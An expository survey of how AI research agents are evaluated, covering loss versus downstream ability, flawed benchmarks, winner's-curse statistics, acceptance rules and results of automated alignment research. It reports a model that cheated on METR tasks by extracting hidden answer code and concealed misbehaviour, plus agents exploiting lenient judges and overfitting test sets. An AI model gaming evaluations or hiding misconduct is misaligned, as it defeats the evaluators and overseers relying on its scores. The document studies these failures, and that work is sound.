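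The weight decay that gives the lowest loss can depend on how much data a model is trained on. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with different amounts of weight decay. For a model with a billion weights, a value of 0.6 gave the lowest loss after training on 20 tokens per weight. After training on 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0.

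Another difficulty is that the loss of small models depends heavily on tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew settings at random and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for models with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. The chance of finding at least one such setting in four random tries is therefore 1 − 0.921⁴ ≈ 28% for the small model and 73% for the larger one. The small model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. An agent that gives each idea one run on a tiny model may mostly be measuring how well the idea suits the current settings.

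Another problem is that training usually continues after the phase the loss measures. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict a huge amount of text. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Han and colleagues found that the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss was often too low for the best results after fine-tuning. The table shows which of the weight decay values they tried worked best, with results after fine-tuning averaged over six reasoning tasks.

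| Model | Tokens per weight | Best value for pretraining loss | Best value after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

More pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two versions of a model with a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard tests. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any later change. An agent can avoid the problem by fine-tuning every candidate before scoring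 it, but then each trial takes more compute and the score is no longer a simple loss.

### From loss to ability

People want a model that answers questions, writes working code and doesn't mislead them. Predicting text takes some of the same abilities. For example, a model can't reliably complete "The capital of Australia is" without some information about Australia. But a model lowers its loss by matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. If a fifth of the texts wrongly continue with "Sydney", the model reaches its lowest loss by giving "Sydney" a probability of 20%.

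Loss and ability are strongly linked across a wide range of models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 6,000 checkpoints. Models trained on the same data to a similar loss had similar results on downstream tests, even when their architectures were very different. Changing the training data shifted this relation substantially. However, the study measured downstream success by the loss on correct answers, which is more similar to training loss than accuracy is. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also measured accuracy, averaged over five tests. Plotted against held-out bits per byte, the results for models of all sizes and training strategies fell on a single curve.

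Scores on single tests are much less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

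Small improvements can take fewer runs to detect in the loss than in accuracy, which is a good reason to search by loss even when accuracy is the real goal. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every method that lowered the loss of a model with 150 million weights also raised its average accuracy on five tests. But a difference of 0.05 in the loss corresponded to only 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy, and the method with the lowest loss did not have the highest accuracy. If the same rate held for the story model, lowering its loss by 0.03 would raise its accuracy by about 0.9 points. With a seed spread of 1.2 points, she would need 28 runs of each version to detect that improvement in the accuracy, compared with seven to detect it in the loss. Measuring bits per byte on the correct answers to a test is a compromise between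 the two. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that this usually gave smoother trends than accuracy.

The link between loss and benchmark scores is weakest among models with nearly the same loss, which is where an agent relies on it most. Similarly, age predicts height well among children from 2 to 16, but poorly among the pupils of one class. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. They correlated each version's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with its scores on those benchmarks. Because lower bits per byte is better, a reliable link would give a correlation near −1. The correlations were +0.02 for grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for school mathematics.

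Noise explains some of this, because scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between versions as they would between repeated runs. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the least noisy test, the grammar test, had the weakest correlation. Changing the tokenizer is also a special case, so other changes may show a stronger correlation.

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the mismatch by splitting the loss on a correct answer into parts. Suppose a model gives the four answers to a multiple-choice question a total probability of 1%, including 0.6% for the correct one, and the rest goes to other text it might write. The loss on the correct answer is −log₂ 0.006 ≈ 7.4 bits. Of this, 6.6 bits come from the low probability of giving any of the four answers, and 0.7 bits from choosing the right one among them. If another version of the model raises the total to 4% and the correct answer to 2.4%,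 the loss falls to 5.4 bits, but the model still picks the same answer. In their measurements, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the part of the loss that depends on the total probability of the listed answers, which has no effect on accuracy.

An average can also hide important changes. *Paloma* warns that frequent strings can dominate it. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a new method doubles the probability the model gives to each correct result. This could be a large advance in arithmetic, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.001 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0007, far less than the story model's seed noise of 0.02. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore predicts test scores from the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. An agent already has these losses and could track the ones that matter for a particular ability if someone tells it which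 tokens to look at.

### Four scores in dispute

Downstream evaluations measure abilities more directly than the loss does, but their scores can be ambiguous. In four cases from 2026, a machine easily produced a number, but people then had to work out what it meant.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that Shen and colleagues used, scores a model's code by running tests hidden from the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct solutions that didn't use a particular implementation. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In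 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and another 5.1% had other faults.

The share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model often failed. But the 82 flawed problems it found are still 16.4% of all 500. If none of them could be solved from the description, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best model at the time had 80.9%. Some models could pass flawed tests because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 supplied a parameter that one description did not require, after recalling it from the software's release notes. Above a certain level, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were also flawed,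 according to NeuronFeed.

FrontierMath contains hundreds of very difficult mathematics problems, all written and checked by expert mathematicians. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and automatic scoring awards one point or none, so a model that solves a problem correctly gets zero if the stored answer is wrong. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Scores rose after the update, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was therefore fairly good for comparing models but poor for judging how much mathematics they could do.

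ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The software that connects a model to the test, called a harness, determines what the model sees and remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, a difference that doesn't involve any mistakes in the test.

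In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other harness also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as the model's developer intended. Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even with its reasoning setting at "none". ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and the other as a measure of what a model can do with its provider's tools. Both measures are reasonable, but according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the second harness with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard one.

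OpenAI had raised the issue in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two features increased Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, because a player that forgets its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again each time.

Sol was also difficult for METR (2026) to evaluate. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on these tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal practice, 71 hours if attempts with cheating are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count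 as successes.

METR considers none of these numbers robust. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model.

### Noise and ambiguity

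More runs reduce noise, but they don't resolve ambiguity about what a test measures. Suppose a test has a systematic error of 3 points, and single runs scatter around the wrong value with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The average of *n* runs then typically misses the true value by √(3² + 1.2²/*n*) points, which is 3.2 points for one run and 3.0 for a hundred. OpenAI ran its model 64 times on each problem and could reliably tell which problems it failed, but the engineers had to read the tests to find out why.

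METR's estimate depends on how cheating is counted, and it is imprecise partly because the test suite has so few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Under METR's standard rule for counting cheating, the estimate is 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. More long tasks would narrow that interval and improve the much higher estimate under another rule, but they wouldn't show how cheating should be counted.

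People can agree, at least in principle, on the correct version of a flawed test, so Epoch could correct a wrong problem and score the models again. For the harness and the cheating, there is no true score until someone decides what the test should measure. An agent can calculate the result of each choice, but it has to be told which result to improve. Karpathy's *autoresearch* avoids this issue by setting the data and the scoring code in advance, so that every experiment tests the same narrow question.

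Laboratory signals can also be unclear, as with the A-Lab's disputed X-ray patterns. Measuring the same sample for longer makes the pattern less noisy, but the two sides may still interpret it differently. Another kind of measurement may settle that dispute because there is a fact about which atoms sit where in the crystal, whereas no further measurement of Astra can settle which harness is right.

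Machine learning makes disputes over measures of success easier to deal with afterwards. METR calculated three time horizons from one set of recorded attempts by rescoring them under different rules. A chemist who wants to apply a different test may have to make another sample. Changing the harness requires new attempts, and each of the two headline runs of Astra cost roughly $20,000 to $26,000, but researchers can repeat the whole test under a different definition with the same model. This makes ambiguity easier to detect and report than in many laboratories, provided the agent records more than the final number.

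### Goals without an agreed score

Some goals have no widely used benchmark, not even a disputed one. Suppose a researcher wants an agent to make a model more honest. A test can check whether the model's statements are true, but a model can be sincerely wrong when it repeats a common misconception, and it can hide something while telling a convenient truth. Counting detected lies is also unreliable, since the count could fall if the model became more honest or if it became better at lying. METR reports that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and warns that if future models show less of this, they may have learned to evade detection.

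The usefulness of an explanation is equally hard to score. One could test whether the explanation helps a person predict what the model will do next. That would give a score, but it would favour an explanation that describes a rule of thumb over one that helps an engineer repair the model. The researcher therefore has to decide how the explanation will be used before the agent starts.

Checking formal proofs by computer leaves almost no room for opinion about whether they are valid. For a set of unsolved problems associated with mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI scores submissions with a program that checks every logical step and that its developers designed to withstand cheating. Someone still has to translate each problem into formal language, and Epoch acknowledges that its translations may contain errors. If one does, a valid proof would solve a different problem. When AI systems write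 ordinary proofs, people have to grade them. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who spent two days grading such proofs at Harvard. They accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some answers were so close to the threshold for acceptance that the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

Many researchers now use another model as the judge. Han and colleagues used one to rate how harmful their models' answers were. A judge can read thousands of answers or logs that no person would have time for, and it can apply criteria that nobody knows how to write as ordinary code. It can also help repair tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, although experts had vetted them all. People checked the flags before Epoch corrected the benchmark.

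OpenAI's search for leaked solutions in its audit of SWE-bench Verified also used both models and people. One model questioned other models about each problem over up to 15 turns, and a second labelled how much they had revealed. For the clearest cases, another judge checked that the questioner hadn't itself given away the solution, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

A judge's errors are more harmful than random noise because an agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose half of a model's explanations are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The score is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. The agent then finds a change that makes the model write more confidently. Only 45% of the explanations are now correct, but the judge still approves 90% of those and now approves 30% of the wrong ones. The score rises to 0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 30%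 = 57%, so the agent keeps the change even though it made the explanations worse.

Asking the same judge again wouldn't reveal this, and a second judge may also approve wrong explanations because they are written confidently. The researcher could correct the score if she knew both approval rates, but they changed when the writing did, so she needs people to label a sample from each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in approval of wrong explanations, she needs about 290 wrong explanations from each version. At the error rates in this example, people would have to read more than 500 explanations per version to find that many, and repeat the work whenever the agent found another way to get wrong explanations approved.

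## Choosing the best of many noisy results

If a research agent tries many changes and picks the one with the best score, that score will usually overstate the change's true benefit, even if the judge is unbiased. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

A measured gain is the true gain plus noise, and noise has probably inflated the highest of many measured gains. Suppose an agent tries a hundred changes to the small story model, none of which has any effect, and the seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of a hundred draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best change will seem to lower the loss by about 0.05.

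Now suppose the changes do have effects. They average zero, but vary with a standard deviation of *t* = 0.01. If the agent knows the original program's average loss precisely, the measured gains have a variance of *t*² + *s*², and on average the real share of a measured gain is

*t*²/(*t*² + *s*²) = 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.2.

The best of a hundred changes then appears to lower the loss by 0.056, but only 0.011 of this is real. Trying a thousand changes would find a better one, but four fifths of its measured gain would still be noise. The real share of the gain rises only if the noise shrinks or the changes differ more in quality.

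### Six improvements from nothing

Agents like Karpathy's try changes one after another. Suppose an agent scores the original program once and then tries 700 changes with no effect, scoring each one once and keeping it if it beats the best recorded score. All 701 scores come from the same distribution, so each of the first *k* scores is equally likely to be the best of them. The *k*th score is therefore a new record with probability 1/*k*, and the expected number of apparent improvements is

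1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1.

The number of records varies between searches with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Half of the records occur within the first 32 changes, so the log looks like successful research, with quick gains at first and slower ones later. By the end, the recorded loss is about 0.06 below the program's true average, although the program has not improved.

This calculation illustrates the mechanism and does not re-analyse any real search. It is not a reason to dismiss the roughly 20 changes that Karpathy's agent kept, for example, because those changes also sped up the training of a larger model.

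Comparing each change with an old record prevents many mistakes. If the agent reran the current program before every comparison, a change with no effect would look better half the time, and the agent would accept about 350 of the 700. But a lucky record also makes the agent reject real improvements. Once the record is 3.1 standard deviations better than the program's true average, a change that improves that average by one standard deviation has only about a 2% chance of beating the record in a single run.

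### Loops that keep whatever scores better

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. The weights stay fixed, so the noise comes from the small number of test questions, not from training. In each round, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop keeps the best version if it beats the current one on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which stays the same for all 20 rounds. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions.

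The hypotheses were fixed in writing before the main experiment, and every condition was run with eight seeds. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for), Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows, in percentage points, the results of simply keeping whatever scored better.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 questions |
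|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 billion weights, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 7 billion weights, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion weights, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 questions, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. On Banking77, the score on the smaller set rose by 12.5 points although the instructions had not improved. Using more questions also led to better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on GSM8K.

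The first rewrite often helped because the starting instruction was only one sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. A harmful rewrite can pass a test of only 16 questions. Suppose it lowers accuracy by 6 points and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 6 points, which is realistic for a test that small. It will still score better than the current instruction 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear to raise accuracy by about 3 points on average.

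Hu and Tang tested three acceptance rules that required stronger evidence before keeping a rewrite. The first accepted a rewrite only if the improvement was statistically significant. With 16 questions, a new instruction then has to get at least five questions right that the old one got wrong, and if it gets exactly five, it can't miss any that the old one got right. In eight runs of the larger model on TREC, this rule accepted only one rewrite, and the average gain fell from 14.0 points to 1.8. The second rule used data from pilot runs to estimate each rewrite's true effect. The third picked the best rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 questions, the second and third rules ended 2.1 and 1.6 points behind keep-if-better on average, though both differences could be chance.

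None of the stricter rules improved on keep-if-better over whole runs. Most of the rewrites that keep-if-better accepted on TREC were real improvements, and a strict test with so few questions rejects most of those along with the bad ones.

A choice can be good even when its score is badly overstated. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published program for improving instructions. With 16 validation questions, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. Given the same total number of evaluations, GEPA still found instructions about as good with 16 questions as with 256, because the smaller set let it try many more instructions.

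These experiments used fairly small models and changed only their instructions. When research agents edit training code, the random seed adds more noise to the results, which should make the winner's curse worse if the ideas differ in quality by the same amount.

### Using the same test again and again

When an agent keeps using the same test, its later proposals also depend on earlier scores, so it may gradually fit its changes to the particular examples in the test. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent had to find a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent tried 34 methods and could check each one against the results of six models. The error on those models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

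Six models make a very small test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found surprisingly little of this problem with larger test sets. The agents worked on eight datasets, including images, text and census data, with at least 5,000 validation examples each. In one experiment, agents that learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

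This restricted feedback also makes it possible to limit the error mathematically. Suppose an agent submits 50 models, and seven of them, including the first, set a new record. The other six records can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. If the training data and random choices are fixed, the search could have reached at most that many different models by its seventh record. With 5,000 validation examples, it is unlikely that any of the 14 million models has a measured accuracy more than 4.7 points from its true accuracy. For a single model chosen in advance, the limit is 2.4 points.

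In practice, the agents probably did better than this limit because good training recipes are simple. One agent developed a small language model with about 30 non-default choices. Fresh agents given a 16-token summary of these choices and no validation data matched its results. Such a short summary can hold little information about particular validation examples. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score whatever it took, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

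These findings are compatible with Hu and Tang's, because the noise in a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Going from 16 questions to 5,000 reduces the noise by a factor of about 18, which would turn an overstatement of 13 to 20 points into roughly one point.

Noise may also explain why some earlier agents seemed to get worse when they searched for longer. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built an agent for data science competitions that reward accurate predictions. They scored every candidate solution on the same fixed test, hid the correct answers from the agent, and used a separate part of the data to choose which solution to submit. With this setup, the agent's average rank kept improving between 24 and 72 hours of search. They attributed the earlier agents' apparent decline to noisy evaluation, such as random data splits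 and bugs that inflated scores, rather than to memorization of the data.

Agents still lose some performance when they choose their final solution. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), the solutions that an agent picked by validation score reached an average percentile of 64.2, while its best solutions by test score reached 71.0. Part of that gap is probably another winner's curse, because the solution with the highest test score was usually lucky on the test.

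### A rule for accepting changes

Hu and Tang's stricter rules used only 16 or 64 questions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested strict rules with much more data. In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each search lasted 200 rounds and used the same evaluation set in every round. The team then checked every accepted change on 50,000 held-out examples. The table shows four of the eight rules they compared, each in 30 searches with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

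| Rule for accepting a change | Real improvement (points) | Accepted changes per search | Accepted changes that did not help, all searches | Overstatement of final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in the round, if better than the current program | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Significance test at 5% for each change | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 5% error allowance divided equally among all possible comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
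| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

REUSE is the team's own rule. The agent learns which changes it may keep but never sees their scores on the evaluation set, so the set can influence later proposals only through the accept-or-reject decisions. The rule divides its error allowance among all the decision histories that could have occurred. For example, after 99 rounds with two acceptances, there are 4,851 possible pairs of rounds and 8² pairs of winners, which multiply to about 310,000 histories.

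As a result, REUSE is lenient at the start and extremely strict later. With an overall limit of 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance for each comparison is 0.0016 in the first round, 50 times the allowance under equal division. By round 100, after two acceptances, it is less than one in a trillion. This may help explain why REUSE did much better than equal division, since large improvements are easiest to find early.

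Sun and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, every change REUSE accepts is a real improvement on the same kind of data. But its final programs were no better than those produced by simply keeping the best score. About 19% of the changes accepted by keeping the best score (75 changes) showed no improvement, although some may have been gains too small to detect with 50,000 examples. These mistakes did little harm to the final program, but they would mislead anyone who read the log to learn which changes work. With 10,000 evaluation examples, keeping the best score still led to 71 mistakes, while equal division caught up, reaching a real improvement of 6.90 points.

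The evidence comes from one dataset and programs that train quickly. An agent with a 500-question benchmark would have far less data for each decision.

### Keeping a program and believing an idea

As the first section explained, a program's score may overstate or understate the quality of the idea behind it. Ning and colleagues published a study of this problem in July 2026 and later revised it. They collected 3,048 programming attempts and, on 18 of their 31 tasks, compared selected programs with freshly written ones. For each idea, AI systems wrote five programs to select from and another twelve as the fresh sample.

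When the AI system worked as an agent, the selected program gained an average of about 1.5 points on the data used to select it and 0.80 points on separate data. Fresh programs for the same idea gained 0.35 points. With a more limited AI system, the selected program gained 0.48 points on separate data and fresh programs gained 0.10. The differences between selected and fresh programs, 0.45 and 0.38 points, are the overstatements of about 0.4 points mentioned in the first section.

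A few tasks account for much of this average, and on the median task the overstatement was only 0.02 or 0.03 points. The four primary tests were about a different question, how best to combine several programs' scores to rank ideas, and found nothing significant.

The overstatement matters less if the researcher reuses the program than if she reuses only the idea. If she copies the program, she keeps whatever made this version better. That advantage was partly real, since programs that beat others for the same idea on one part of the data also tended to do so on another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.68). But if she recommends the idea in a paper, other people will write their own programs, and the fresh sample better predicts their results. The same is true if an agent bases its next ten experiments on the idea instead of the code.

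Repeating the selected program with more seeds wouldn't reveal this difference. Between 69% and 83% of the programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds, while different programs for one idea varied by about one point. Ning and colleagues calculated that a second seed per program would be worthwhile only if writing and checking a program took at least about ten times as long as running it. In their experiments it took about three times as long, so writing another program was the better use of time. Neural networks usually have more seed noise than these classifiers, so this threshold may be different for them.

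### What the remedies cost

The protection against a lucky seed that takes the least compute is to test each change with a single run and repeat only the most promising ones. The table compares three ways to use 100 training runs on the story model, assuming, as before, a seed noise of 0.02 and true effects that vary by 0.01.

| Use of 100 runs | Measured gain of the winner | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
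| 100 changes, one run each | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| 25 changes, four runs each | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 60 changes, one run each, then ten new runs for each of the best four | 0.020 | 0.016 |

In the last row, the measured gain uses only the new runs. It is still too high because the agent picks the best of four, but by 0.004 instead of 0.045. This approach also finds better changes for the same number of runs, so there is little reason to trust a search that omits it.

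*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* gives an example of reseeding. Its agent trained a small network to steer a spacecraft towards a target and measured the spacecraft's final distance from the target. Ten runs of the original configuration missed by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26. After 57 experiments, the best single run missed by 0.094 metres. The framework then trained the two leading configurations with ten new seeds each and chose the more reproducible one, which missed by 0.101 metres on average.

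The improvement here was large enough to be clear without the 30 extra runs. The repeats were more useful for choosing between the finalists. In a second problem, docking without entering a forbidden zone, the network with the best single score (0.33, where lower is better) averaged 0.61 with new seeds. A wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so the framework chose it.

The framework accepts a result if it improves on the original program by at least two standard deviations. This threshold is a sensible minimum, but it can't distinguish between good configurations. In the steering problem, any network that missed by less than about 3.5 metres would pass. The study also ran the agent only once on each problem, so it doesn't show how much the outcome of the search varies from run to run.

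If the agent has fitted its changes to a particular test set, the gain has to be measured on fresh data, because new seeds don't help. Hu and Tang found that scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. With 16 selection questions, this added 128 evaluations to a search that used 1,280, and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still about as large as the average real gain, so detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred new questions. Replacing the selection set in every round did not lead to better instructions, but they tested this in only one setting, with three seeds.

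Fresh text for measuring a language model's loss is very easy to get, but people have to write and check fresh problems for a benchmark like SWE-bench. It therefore makes sense to save those problems for the final test and not use them for every decision during the search.

Stricter thresholds need no extra runs, but they can reject real improvements. Experiments so far suggest they are worthwhile when the evaluation set is large and the researcher wants to know which changes help. If she only wants a good final program, keeping every change that improves the score and testing the result on fresh data may work just as well.

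A final test on other tasks protects against changes that suit only one dataset. Only the original and final programs have to run, so with ten new tasks and three seeds the test takes 60 runs, whether the agent tried 70 changes or 7,000. There is less direct evidence for this remedy than for reseeding, but in *cua-speedrun* the seventh model exposed a failure that hadn't been visible with the first six. The tasks also have to remain unused until the end. If an agent runs ten separate searches that produce equally good programs and reports only the best final test score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

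## What research agents have achieved under clear and unclear scoring

If the five premises explain why machine learning research is easy to automate, research agents should do best where runs are short and a program scores the result, and worse where people have to judge it. The 2026 studies mostly fit this prediction, but scoring isn't the only difference between the successes and the failures.

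### Better training recipes

In May 2026, Ning, Li and colleagues gave agents three small training programs to improve (*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*).

| Task | Score to improve | Main limit | Trials | Start | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Held-out bits per byte | 16 megabytes for code and model, ten minutes of training on eight GPUs | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 (0.81% lower) |
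| NanoChat-D12 | Average test score of a 12-layer language model | Fixed training time | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 (38.7% higher) |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Training time of an image classifier | At least 96% accuracy | 97 | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds (4.59% lower) |

Each agent had a specialty, such as the optimizer or the training data. It read a log of earlier trials, wrote down a hypothesis, edited the program and submitted it to scoring code that it could not change. No human chose or repaired a trial during the search. Of the 1,197 trials, 45 set a new best score, 592 ran properly but did not beat the best score, and 560 crashed or broke a limit.

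Some of these failures were useful. In Parameter Golf, one change to the loss improved the score but made the submission 2,056 bytes too large. A later trial kept the change and saved the space elsewhere.

The largest percentage in the table, from the NanoChat task, is probably not the most impressive result. The agents switched to a faster attention routine and used the time they saved to train on more text, raising the target from 12 tokens per model weight to 130. Much of the gain therefore came from more training within the time limit. The starting score also came from a single run.

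The agents' small gain on Parameter Golf came on top of a public record. Contestants had already lowered the score from 1.2244 to 1.0810, and the agents added about 6% to that improvement. In all three tasks, the agents combined known techniques. The team saw nothing as new as the transformer was when it was introduced, and considers its method less suitable for questions whose evidence is subjective or can't be checked automatically.

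Agents are also getting better at interpreting scores. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that tests each part of a proposed method with an ablation. Because some parts only work together, the agent keeps any others that the part being tested depends on. On 36 automatically scored tasks, from speeding up programs to developing models, it averaged 0.646, compared with 0.583 for an existing agent with the same language model.

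### Alignment problems with a score

Anthropic has tested agents on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its first study was about training a strong model with answers from a weaker one, a stand-in for supervising AI systems more capable than people.

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. The score is the share of this 20-point gap that the strong model closes when trained only on the teacher's answers. A score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

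In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a task in which models had to tell which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The best method also worked on two other tasks, scoring 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

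The gain did not carry over to production training. Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training software, and the improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account gives its earlier score as 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested in production training. The researchers suspect that they adapted the idea poorly, but also say that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the specific models and data they were developed on.

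*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model, and they could train it for about 30 minutes on one GPU with each method they tried.

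Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The agents' score was the geometric mean, across these benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that they closed. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gets √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and a method that makes no progress on even one benchmark gets zero. This discourages agents from improving only the easiest benchmark.

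The best methods reduced all ten failures. The share of the gap they closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success). They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

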